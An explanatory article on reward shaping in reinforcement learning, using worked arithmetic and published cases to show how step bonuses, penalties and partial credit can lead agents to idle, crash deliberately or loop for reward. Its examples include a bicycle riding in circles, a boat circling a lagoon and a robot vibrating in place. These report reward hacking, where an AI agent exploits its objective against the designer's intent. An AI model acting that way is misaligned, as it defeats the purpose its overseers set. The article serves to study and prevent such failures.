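# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: how small step rewards can draw an agent away from its goal

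## Why designers add rewards along the way

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. After every action, code written by the designer computes the reward as a number. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards, usually small ones for apparent progress, so that the agent has something to learn from before it reaches the goal. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, note that well-designed shaping can make learning significantly faster, but that naively written rewards can conflict with the behaviour the designer wanted. Both effects occur because the agent learns to maximise its total reward, including the extra rewards.

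### A small grid

A gridworld, the standard toy problem in reinforcement learning, is a board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. This one has a start (S), a goal (G) and a wall (#) with a gap at each end.

```
.  .  .  .  G
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .
.  .  .  .  .
S  .  .  .  .
```

The *state* is the agent's situation, which on this board is the cell it occupies. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state, and here the choices are up, down, left and right. A move into the wall or off the edge leaves the agent where it was. A *policy* assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run, from S until the agent enters a *terminal state*, after which it receives no more reward. G is the only terminal state here. The move into G earns 10 and every other move earns 0.

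The agent's score for an episode is its *return*, the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, T is the number of moves, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route across the board, which takes eight moves, returns 0.9⁷ × 10, or about 4.78, while a twelve-move route returns about 3.14. With γ = 1, both routes would return 10, so the return would not favor the shorter one.

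Discounting also keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends. A reward of r on every move adds up to r/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9, receiving 1 per move forever is worth 10, the same as reaching the goal on the next move.

Some designers leave γ at 1 and penalize each step instead. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, uses a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the return is the negative of the travel time. The best route on the board above would then have a return of −8.

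Most tasks also involve chance. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a grid on which a move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The same policy then earns different returns on different runs, so training aims to maximize the average return, called the *expected return*.

### Nothing to learn from

Researchers call a reward *sparse* when it arrives only on rare events, such as reaching the goal. This is a problem because most moves then give a learning algorithm no reward to learn from.

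Q-learning, a common method, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of cell and move. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from making move a in cell s and playing well from then on. When the move earns r and leads to cell s′, the method adjusts the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α is a small number such as 0.1, and the maximum is taken over the moves a′ available in the new cell. Suppose every entry in the table starts at 0. Until the agent first enters G, every reward is also 0, so the bracket equals 0 and the table doesn't change, even after ten thousand moves. When the agent first reaches G, only the entry for its last move changes, from 0 to 1. The move before that gets its first credit only when the agent next makes it, and that credit is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.09. Credit therefore spreads back from the goal about one cell at a time.

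So learning can't start until the first success, which an agent with an empty table can only reach by luck. On this board luck is good enough, since an agent that moves at random takes about 128 moves on average to get from S to G. But if the designer ends every episode after eight moves, which is enough for the best route, random play succeeds about once in 6,550 episodes, because only ten of the 65,536 possible eight-move sequences end at G. On an open board of 50 by 50 cells, the average rises to about 25,000 moves, while the best route takes 98.

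Boards are forgiving, too, since a wandering agent can't fall over. Martin (2004), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away, in a task where the run ends as soon as the bicycle leans more than 12 degrees. An agent that steers at random will be on the ground long before the goal makes any difference to it. In complex problems, Martin writes, the chance that an initial random policy reaches the goal "could be vanishingly small". With a shaping reward based on the lean of the bicycle and its angle to the goal, the agent stopped falling after 40 to 60 falls. (The learning algorithm was new as well, so shaping can't take all the credit.)

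Agents can sometimes learn from sparse rewards. Wiewiora (2017), in *Reward Shaping*, gives chess as an example of a game with an obvious natural reward, winning, that comes too seldom to guide early learning. Chess programs have since learned from wins and losses alone by playing against themselves, which guarantees an opponent of the right strength. A robot learning to walk has no such opponent, so its designer will probably be tempted to reward it for staying upright.

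### Shaping before computers

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained how to teach a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard door with its nose. He advised the trainer to reward steps towards this behaviour instead of waiting for the dog to do it. The trainer first rewards any movement, then only a turn towards the cupboard, then only a step nearer to it, and finally only movements that bring the nose close to the handle. Skinner thought a beginner could manage this in five minutes.

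*The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) identifies that article as the first to use the term in print. Skinner had discovered the technique eight years earlier, on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl. He had apparently never used it on a dog. In 1952 the magazine *LOOK* challenged him to try and brought him a Dalmatian, which he had running up a wall within twenty minutes.

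What makes the method work is that the standard keeps rising. Once the dog reliably faces the cupboard, facing the cupboard stops paying.

Skinner also described shaping by accident. A busy mother answers her child only when it raises its voice. Once she gets used to the new volume, she answers only still louder calls. Skinner remarked that she behaves as if someone had assigned her to teach the child to be annoying. The child has correctly learned that loud calls get answers.

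Robotics researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. Martin, who cites 1994 papers by Colombetti and Dorigo and by Mataric, defines shaping as the introduction of small rewards for partial progress towards the goal. That definition leaves out the trainer's practice of raising the standard for a reward as the learner improves. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, observes that an owner may enjoy repeatedly adjusting the rewards while training a pet, but that it's not clear anyone can or should do so with a robot. Some researchers do change the rewards during training, but more often the designer writes the extra rewards into a fixed reward function, so the first small step earns the same reward throughout training. A dog trained that way could easily keep repeating the first step and never learn the rest of the task.

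### What the agent actually maximises

The reward an agent trains on therefore has two parts:

trained reward = true reward + shaping reward

The *true reward* measures what the designer wants achieved, and the *shaping reward* is added only to help the agent learn. The agent trains on their sum, which Klassen writes as R′ = R + F, where F is the shaping reward and can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Because a return is a discounted sum of rewards, the return the agent trains on is its true return plus the discounted sum of the shaping rewards.

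That makes it easy to say when shaping changes the best behaviour. Let policy A walk the eight-move route and let policy B do something else. B overtakes A when

(extras earned by B) − (extras earned by A) > (true return of A) − (true return of B)

On the small board, policy B never reaches G, so its true return is 0 and A leads by 4.78. If the extra rewards come to 1 for A and 6 for B, the totals are 5.78 and 6, and B becomes the better policy by total reward. The lead also shrinks as the goal gets farther away. If the goal were thirty moves away, with the same discount factor, A would lead by only 0.47, and small extra rewards could cancel that. This is a problem because a distant goal is the reason designers add extra rewards.

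According to Knox, the reward function and the discount factor together rank all policies by expected return, so the ranking is fixed before training starts. If a designer wants A but trains on a reward that ranks B first, an agent that settles on B is following the reward it was given. The simulated cyclist of Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) likewise rode in circles because circling earned it reward.

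Designers often can't foresee the problem because they don't write down the true reward and the shaping rewards separately. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found shaping in 13. They examined eight of those 13 in full, and none explicitly separated its shaping rewards from its true reward. Knox would prefer designers to avoid shaping in general, and to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Knox advises those who shape anyway to first write a true reward that is sound by itself and to keep the shaping rewards separate from it. This seems right, if only because checking the inequality above requires knowing which term is which.

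### A changed optimum and a hindered learner

Shaping can also do harm without changing the best policy. Suppose the designer of the small board adds a reward of 0.1 for every move that ends in S. An agent can collect this reward forever by bumping against the edge, for a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Walking to G still returns 4.78, so it remains the best policy.

The learner's table doesn't reflect that yet. Before its first visit to G, it has received rewards only at S, and the table entries for bumping against the edge climb towards 1. An agent that mostly picks the move with the highest entry will mostly stay put. If it occasionally tries a random move, it still needs at least eight moves to reach G, while the table keeps drawing it back to S. It may take far longer to find the goal than an agent with no shaping, which wanders freely.

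Raise the extra to 0.5 per move and staying at S returns 5. Now the best policy itself has changed.

The two agents look identical because both sit in the corner, but they need different remedies. More exploration or longer training may well help the agent that earns 0.1 per move, because reaching the goal still earns the most reward. The same effort will only make the agent that earns 0.5 sit in the corner more reliably. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policy under stated conditions. Parr warns that a terrible choice of shaping reward can still slow learning and waste exploration, even when the optimal policy is unchanged.

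A designer can often tell which case applies by comparing the agent's return with what the intended behaviour would earn under the trained reward. If the walk to G would earn 4.78, an agent that sits at S for a return of 1 has failed to learn the task that reward defines, while an agent that sits there for a return of 5 has learned it perfectly.

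## Small rewards for staying safe: when idling beats the goal

In the last example, the agent earned its extra reward in one corner of the board. Designers more often give a *step bonus*, a small positive reward on every step that meets some condition. Often the condition is only that nothing has gone wrong, for example that a robot hasn't fallen or a car hasn't crashed. An agent can collect that bonus anywhere, for as long as the episode lasts. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent stops collecting the bonus.

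### The break-even point

Suppose every step that doesn't end the episode pays b, and arriving at the goal pays G and ends it. An agent that stays safe and never arrives collects b forever, which is worth b/(1 − γ). An agent that arrives on step n collects the bonus n − 1 times and then G:

return from arriving = b(1 − γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ⁻¹G

Subtracting the return from idling leaves

(arriving) − (idling) = γⁿ⁻¹ [ G − b/(1 − γ) ]

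The factor in front of the bracket is always positive, so idling is better whenever

G < b/(1 − γ)

The result does not depend on the distance n, because both agents earn the same bonuses until the last step before the goal. At that step, an agent can either take G or keep collecting b forever.

With a step bonus of b = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the break-even goal reward is 10. A goal reward of 9 is ninety times the bonus, but an agent right next to the goal still gets a higher return by never entering it. If the designer raises γ to 0.999, perhaps to make a distant goal count for more, the break-even reward rises to 100.

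Distance still shrinks the advantage of reaching the goal over idling, as it did on the small board. If the goal gives a reward of 11 and is 200 steps away, the return from reaching it is only 0.135 higher than the return from idling, and both are about 10. A learner that has to estimate both returns from noisy experience could easily miss a gap that small.

The break-even point rises when moving towards the goal is risky. Parr gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for keeping a bicycle balanced. If turning towards the goal might cause a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. In the example with a break-even point of 10, if the final move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the episode with no reward, the goal reward must exceed 12.5.

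Reward functions written by language models can contain the same error. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a model write shaping rewards for DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk to the goal. One of the functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time, while agents with hand-written shaping solved it every time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards from an unbroken run of forward steps could total up to 0.02/0.01 = 2, while reaching the goal gave at most 1.

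### Time limits

Without discounting, an endless bonus would be worth infinitely much, so designers who set γ to 1 usually cap the number of steps. With a limit of T steps, idling earns bT and walking straight to the goal earns b(n − 1) + G, so idling wins when

G < b(T − n + 1)

Suppose an episode is limited to 1,000 steps, the goal is 20 steps away and the agent gets a bonus of 0.01 for each step before it reaches the goal. Idling earns 10 and walking to the goal earns 0.19 + G, so idling wins if G is below 9.81. Oddly, a more distant goal needs a smaller reward to beat idling. If the goal were 900 steps away, idling would win only for G below 1.01, because an agent that arrives late has little bonus left to lose.

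An agent that can observe the time step can do better than either by waiting beside the goal and stepping in on the thousandth step, for a return of 9.99 + G. Raising G doesn't fix this, because the agent gets G whether or not it waits, and each step of delay adds another 0.01.

Discounting can also cause delay, even with no bonus for waiting. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes training a four-legged robot to reach a target up to five metres away within six seconds. The robot was rewarded for being at the target only in the final second. Penalties for effort and jerky movement applied throughout and were larger when it walked. At γ = 0.99, delaying a penalty by 100 steps cuts it to 37% of its original value, so the robot learned to stand still and then sprint for the target at the last moment. To counter this, the researchers added a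 penalty for standing still more than half a metre from the target.

### Alive bonuses in simulated walking

The best-documented step bonus is the "alive bonus" in simulated walking. Humanoid-v1, a standard test task, gives a two-legged figure a reward of 5 for every step it stays upright, up to 1,000 steps. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that a figure that stands still therefore earns nearly 5,000. Other researchers had counted a score of 2,500 as success, but the figure can reach that by standing still for about half the episode. The paper's random-search method found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps.

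The break-even formula doesn't explain this case, because no goal ends the episode. A good walker collects the same bonus as a standing figure, plus a reward for moving forward, so walking is still the best policy. The paper calls the standing policies likely local optima, meaning they beat every similar policy but aren't the best overall.

The bonus changes how much reward the agent loses by falling while it is still learning. Suppose moving forward adds 2 per step to the bonus of 5. A clumsy walker that falls after k steps earns 7k, so it must stay up for 715 steps to earn more than the 5,000 it would get for standing still. If the bonus were 1, it would need only 334 steps. With no bonus, a single step forward would earn more than standing still.

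*Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker, and its results fit this arithmetic. The trained policies were scored without the bonus for a fair comparison, and the bonus of 1 scored by far the best. With a bonus of 5 the walker balanced without taking a step, and with too small a bonus it fell forward. Standing still was also a bigger problem when the policy chose target angles for the joints instead of forces, because one fixed set of angles is enough to hold the pose. The risk of idling therefore depends partly on how easily the agent can find the idle behaviour.

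*ClipUp* (2020) and *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) also report agents that stand still. Like the random-search study, both removed the bonus during training. Removing it doesn't suit every method, as the falling walker shows. All three studies used algorithms that vary a whole policy and compare total scores. *Simple random search* suggests that the bonus was probably meant to help agents that pick their actions partly at random and so never stand completely still.

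Designers still use survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for humanoid movement, gives the agent a constant survival reward at every step. The reward is meant to discourage the agent from ending episodes early and to keep its total reward positive despite the penalties usually used in movement training.

### Penalties that make failure attractive

The usual way to make an agent finish faster is to penalize every step. This also gives the agent a reason to end the episode any way it can, including by failing.

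Suppose each step that doesn't end the episode costs 0.1, the goal pays 10 and is 200 steps away, and a crash costs 5 and ends the episode. With no discounting, crashing at once scores −5. Succeeding takes 199 penalties and then the goal, for −19.9 + 10 = −9.9. The agent does better to crash. If c is the penalty per step and K the cost of a crash, an immediate crash wins when

c(n − 1) > G + K

With these numbers, that covers every goal more than 151 steps away. The designer could cut the step penalty to 0.07, or make the crash cost more than 9.9. (Some published driving rewards rank a crash above staying parked, as Knox found, though there the cause is a reward for progress.)

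An agent that is still learning can fall into this trap much nearer the goal, because the trap depends on how long the agent's current policy takes to get there. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a case that went viral on the Chinese web, where many readers related it to their own working lives. In a simple game, a wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a boulder, which killed it, and lost 0.1 for every second without a catch. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the boulder.

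Catching a sheep scores better than hitting the boulder at once, provided the chase takes less than 110 seconds, so the rewards didn't make hitting the boulder the best policy. But an untrained wolf seldom catches anything. If a hunt lasts 30 seconds and brings a penalty of 3, the wolf has to succeed in more than one hunt in five before hunting scores better than hitting the boulder. One of the designers blamed too little training, and with more of it the wolf did learn to catch sheep. The evidence, a newsletter's account of a Chinese news article, is thin on detail, but the arithmetic supports the designer's explanation.

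*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same problem in a simpler system, a simulated pendulum that must stay upright. When the researchers used costs and ended the episode if the pendulum leaned too far, tipping over became a local optimum because it stopped the costs from accumulating. An alive bonus or a penalty for ending early can fix this, but the designer then has to tune its size. The researchers suggest rewarding good positions by default instead of assigning costs to bad ones.

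A recent robot-arm study may have run into the same problem. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), an arm had to reach a goal among pillars, with a penalty of 0.05 per step and 0.2 per collision. In early runs a collision ended the episode, and agents trained without the study's extra safety reward ended up with a collision rate of 100%. The paper doesn't trace the cause, but if those runs used the same values, the penalty for a collision was only as large as the penalty for four more steps, so agents could have lost less reward by crashing early than by continuing. The researchers changed the simulation so that a collision no longer ends the episode. The arm can now pass through a pillar, and it receives the collision penalty for every step it spends inside.

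Ending an episode can also cancel other penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses a training method that gives each safety violation a probability of ending the episode and scales down that step's reward, including any penalties, to match. If a movement uses enough power to earn a penalty of 2, and also breaks a safety limit badly enough to give a 0.9 chance of termination, the penalty shrinks to 0.2. To prevent this, the paper makes every reward term zero or positive, so that a violation can only reduce the robot's reward.

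Penalties for particular actions needn't have these effects. *RLVP* (2026) advises designers to penalise a concrete action rather than a lack of progress, and to keep the outcome reward as the main incentive. In its experiments, such a penalty cut destructive actions to a sixth of their previous level, and the agent issued more productive commands.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Turning penalties into rewards may look like a mere change of scale, as when a thermometer switches from Celsius to kelvin. Whether it is one depends on who controls the length of the episode. Adding c to every reward in an episode of T steps adds

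c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return, or cT without discounting. If every episode has the same length, every policy gains the same amount and their order doesn't change. If the agent can end the episode, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. Knox states the condition exactly: a shift is harmless if, from each state, all possible runs have the same length. That rules out ordinary tasks with a goal or a way to fail. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is always safe.

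In Knox's grid, every move gives a reward of −1. Adding 1 to every reward makes all routes score 0, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. Adding 2 instead gives the agent a reward of 1 for every move, so it does best by never reaching the goal.

Zero isn't an arbitrary point on the reward scale. An agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so ending the episode is equivalent to receiving 0 on every later step. A reward of −1 is worse than that, and a reward of +1 is better.

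This caused trouble in imitation learning, where the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice between them can matter more than what the classifier learns.

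With the classifier's learning switched off and its output D fixed at 0.5 for every move, the first formula gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step, which carries no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, an agent trained on this constant still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. Staying up was most of the task, and any positive constant rewards that. On two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same formula failed completely, even with a working classifier and 600 demonstrations.

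A three-state example explains the failure. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead step back from 2 to 1 and repeat the first move before finishing. Even if the step back earns nothing, at γ = 0.99 the direct route wins only if the reward for the first move is below about 2% of the reward for the last. A fully trained classifier makes it about 63%, so the detour pays. (The detour is a positive cycle, which the next section takes up.)

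*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested both constants on five small grid tasks, a clean test of a shift. The table gives the share of test runs in which the agent completed the task.

| Task | +0.69 every step | −0.69 every step |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal in an empty room | 0% | 100% |
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal | 0% | 25% |
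| Open the red door out of four | 0% | 38% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | 0% | 0% |
| Reach the goal without touching lava | 0% | 65% |

In the empty room, reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, so an agent trying to end it must solve the task. The agent could therefore get its perfect score there without knowing anything about the task. With four doors, any door ends the episode, and the agent went to the nearest one. In the fourth task, opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open, and the agent never completed the sequence. Training the classifier on 1,000 expert runs hardly helped the always-positive formula, which reached 3% in the empty room and 0% elsewhere.

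Kostrikov and colleagues proposed adding a state that the agent enters when the episode ends and learning a reward for being there, rather than treating the end as worth zero. The agent can then finish when the expert would without giving up a stream of rewards. With this change, the robot arm learned its tasks. A designer with a hand-written step bonus b could do something similar by adding b/(1 − γ) to the reward for reaching the goal, which compensates the agent for all the bonuses it gives up.

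The learned version's weakness is that it represents every ending by the same state. Jena and colleagues found that it opened the correct door out of four only 26% of the time. They preferred the formula log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative and succeeded in at least 91% of runs on every task. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned against that formula when the end of an episode still counts as zero. Early in training, the classifier easily identifies the untrained agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode quickly. The formula still succeeded on these five grids, but they are small, and each result comes from three training runs.

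## Partial credit for moving in the right direction

If an agent stands still to collect a reward for each step, a designer may reward progress toward the goal instead, so that standing still earns nothing. This works only if the agent can't be rewarded twice for the same progress. If moving toward the goal is rewarded and moving away has no matching penalty, the agent can back away, approach again and collect the reward each time.

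### A round trip that pays

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a short line of positions, where G is the goal.

```
A  B  C  D  G
```

The move from D into G earns a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Every other move earns −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for moving from A to B, B to C and C to D. Each of these moves now earns 2, while a move to the left still earns −1.

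Without discounting, riding straight from A to G returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Riding from A to B and back returns 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves the bicycle where it began. After 107 round trips, the agent has collected more than it would have by riding to the goal, and it can keep going. Under the true reward, each round trip returns −2.

With a time limit, the agent reaches the goal at the last moment instead of never reaching it. With 1,000 moves available, its best plan is to make 498 round trips and then ride to G on the last four moves, for a return of 604. As with a step bonus, raising the goal reward doesn't change that plan.

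Discounting removes the problem only if γ is low enough. The round trip earns an average of 0.5 per move, so it works much like a step bonus of 0.5. The break-even formula for step bonuses then gives 0.5/(1 − γ) = 100, or γ = 0.995. At γ = 0.99, the best policy rides straight to the goal. At γ = 0.999, an agent at D can earn about 499 by riding back and forth between D and C, so it never moves to the adjacent goal to collect the reward of 100.

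### The loop test

A *positive cycle* is a sequence of moves that returns the agent to its starting state with a net gain in reward. To test a reward function for one, we can add up the rewards around each closed loop and check whether any sum is above zero.

A run that visits some state twice contains a loop, and cutting the loop out leaves a shorter run that is still possible. If no loop has a positive total reward, cutting loops out never lowers the undiscounted return, so the agent gains nothing by going round them. But the agent can raise its return without limit by repeating any loop whose total is positive. Only loops that repeat no state before returning to their start need checking, because every other loop can be split into these.

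On Klassen's line, a bonus of b for each move to the right makes a round trip worth b − 2, so the agent loses reward on the trip if the bonus is below 2. The same limit holds on the small board from the first section if each move carries a penalty of 1 and "progress" means fewer cells to the goal, counted along rows and columns. Each successful move changes that count by exactly one, so a closed loop must contain as many retreats as advances. A small bonus could therefore work for years until a designer created a positive cycle by reducing the move penalty, even with the bonus unchanged. Subtracting 3 for each retreat avoids this dependence, and a later section develops that idea into a general repair.

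A test for loops that give an agent a net reward is only as reliable as its description of the state. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 5 for picking up a coin. If the coin doesn't reappear, an agent that returns to the same cell is in a new state, one with no coin, so it hasn't completed a loop. If the coin reappears, the agent completes the loop and gains 5 minus the penalty for walking.

A reward function can also pass the test and still be wrong. Knox sets two exercises on a grid. In the first, each move towards the goal earns 1 and all other moves earn 0. An agent that maximises its return would never finish, since stepping back and forth earns 1 every two moves, while an agent n moves from the goal gets only n for going straight there. The second exercise pays 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for anything else. Stepping back and forth now loses 1 per round trip, so the positive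 cycle is gone. Knox still counts this reward function as misaligned, and asks what happens if the goal moves or the designer was wrong about which moves lead to it. The agent would then follow the designer's mistaken route.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known positive cycle comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place.

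*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article on how to teach a computer to ride a bicycle, describes an agent that learned to balance. The agent sensed the lean of the bicycle, how that lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each time step it chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. In one run, it never got further than seven metres in the first 151 attempts. On average, an agent needed about 500 falls before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, when training stopped. Randløv considered it a great advantage of the method that the trainer needs to know only which states are good and which to avoid, not how to solve the problem.

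Punishing the agent for falling did not teach it which way to ride, so it needed further feedback to reach a goal. In their first experiments, according to the passage Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They blamed the missing punishment and acknowledged that their reward function rewarded the circling.

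Under a simplified version of the reward, the agent can earn more by circling than by reaching the goal. Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. Half of each circle brings it closer by the circle's diameter, so a lap with a radius of 20 metres earns about 40 points, and a lap with a radius of 50 metres earns about 100. Riding straight to a goal a kilometre away earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. The bicycle can earn the same from 25 of the small laps or ten of the large ones, and then keep earning. Every circle earns about 0.32 points per metre ridden, so this reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one radius to another. The size of the circles the agent actually rode presumably depended more on how the bicycle handled.

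If the agent also lost a point for each metre it moved away from the goal, every lap would earn a total of zero points. Riding to the goal would still earn 1,000 points, and circling would only delay the arrival.

The agent did eventually learn to reach its goal, though not elegantly. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, says that it took thousands of practice rides to learn not to fall and thousands more to learn to ride to a goal, and that the result was "a rather drunken behavior at best". (Randløv's figure of 500 falls is for balancing alone and much lower than Cook's.)

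Cook also had trouble with rewards on his own bicycle simulator. At every instant, his controller simulated pushing the handlebars left, pushing them right and leaving them alone, each followed by doing nothing until the bicycle crashed. It then picked the action with the best score. When the score was time spent upright, the bicycle nearly stopped and did stunts, such as spinning its handlebars in circles. When Cook rewarded speed, it swooped from side to side, because each swoop made it briefly faster. When he rewarded a straight path, it rode very straight but fell over at once, because staying up required steering.

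The swooping seems related to the circling, since both arise when a system scores gains but ignores losses. It isn't strictly a positive cycle, because the controller compared three forecasts at each instant instead of adding up rewards over the whole ride. Cook gave up on scores and asked people who had practised on the simulator how they steered. They said they watched the lean, and a two-neuron controller built on that advice worked almost immediately.

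### Soccer and boats

Partial credit for an event can create a cycle just as easily as partial credit for movement. Ng, Harada and Russell described a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, since a team needs the ball to score. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and touch it repeatedly. The first touch was real partial progress, but after that the robot could keep earning the reward without its team scoring.

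Andre and Teller, who also worked on soccer-playing programs, scored their teams in a way that prevents this kind of accumulation. They ranked the achievements in a game from getting near the ball, the least important, up to outscoring the opponent, and gave each its own decimal place in the final score. The lowest item could contribute less than a thousandth and the next less than a hundredth, so each item outweighed all the lower ones combined. A team could not make up for a lost match by staying near the ball. This scheme scores a whole game at the end, which suits methods that compare complete policies. An agent that learns from a reward at each step would need another way to limit the total reward from small achievements.

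A more famous case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than was possible by finishing the course normally.

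OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward, without adding a shaping reward, and assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The game's designers presumably placed the targets to draw players along the course. This is the usual purpose of partial credit, and it works on people who already want to win. For the agent, the lagoon was a positive cycle because the targets reappeared. If each target had given points only once per race, a second lap of the lagoon would have earned nothing.

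OpenAI suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring from many similar games that a race is for finishing. The first two bring in people's judgement about the race, which the score had left out. The post was more doubtful about the third, since a reward inferred from other games could carry over their mistakes. (People who give feedback can also create positive cycles by accident, as a later section describes.)

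A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) reduced the boat race to a board small enough to work out by hand. The track is a ring of eight cells, and every second cell has an arrow on it. The agent earns a reward whenever it enters an arrow cell moving clockwise. The designer wants the agent to go round the track, which takes it into four arrow cells in eight moves. An agent that keeps stepping back off an arrow and onto it again enters one arrow cell every two moves. Both behaviors earn the same average reward per move, however large the reward for each arrow is, so the agent has no incentive to go round the track instead of stepping back and forth.

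The loop test needs a slight change for the ring, because a lap of the track is a closed loop that the designer wants to reward. When the task has no end, the test should compare loops by their average reward per move. The intended loop must have a higher average than every other loop, but here it only ties for the highest.

### A robot that vibrates in place

The same loop appeared more recently in a method for improving robots after their training. *Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method leaves this model unchanged and trains a small network to correct its movements, using a store of earlier runs. At each step, the system looks up a stored moment that resembles the present one. The simplest reward in the paper measures how closely the robot's next camera view matches the view that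 came next in the stored run.

The researchers point out that a robot could exploit this reward by finding a pose that looks right and "vibrating in place", which keeps the match high without making progress on the task. With a match of 0.95 out of 1, the robot would earn 0.95 per step until the episode ended. They describe this as a possible failure and don't show a run in which it happened.

They therefore replaced the simple reward with one that has five parts:

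reward = 0.1 × match + 20 × gain + 0.3 × (1 − stillness) − 20 × match × shortfall × stillness − 0.01

Here *match* is the similarity between the new view and the stored next view. *Gain* is the improvement in the match since the previous step, or zero if the match got worse. *Stillness* is the similarity between the robot's new view and its previous one. *Shortfall* is how far the change in the match falls below 0.005, so it grows when the match gets worse. The last term penalizes the robot for taking time.

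When a robot stands perfectly still, the change in the match is 0, the shortfall is 0.005 and stillness is 1. The stillness penalty is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 times the match, which cancels the first term. Only the time penalty remains, so the robot's reward is −0.01 per step.

Suppose instead that the robot vibrates, swaying between two poses with matches of 0.93 and 0.95, and that consecutive views are 0.98 similar. The table applies the published weights to these values.

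| Step | Match | Gain | Motion | Idling penalty | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still at 0.95 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 | −0.095 | −0.01 | −0.010 |
| Sway from 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.400 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.491 |
| Sway from 0.95 to 0.93 | 0.093 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.456 | −0.01 | −0.367 |

Swaying in and out once yields a net reward of 0.491 − 0.367, or about 0.12, so the robot can still gain reward by repeating the cycle. The formula does penalize retreat, through the shortfall, and the penalty of 0.456 is more than the 0.4 that the approach earned. But the robot also receives the match bonus on both steps, and it avoids the idling penalty on the step that improves the match. In this example, raising the penalty's weight from 20 to about 26 would reduce the loop's net reward to zero.

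A second loop works without any change in the match. If the robot moves while keeping the match at 0.95, it gets a small positive net reward whenever consecutive views are less than about 0.975 similar. This happens mainly because the motion term rewards any change in the view, including changes caused by vibrating.

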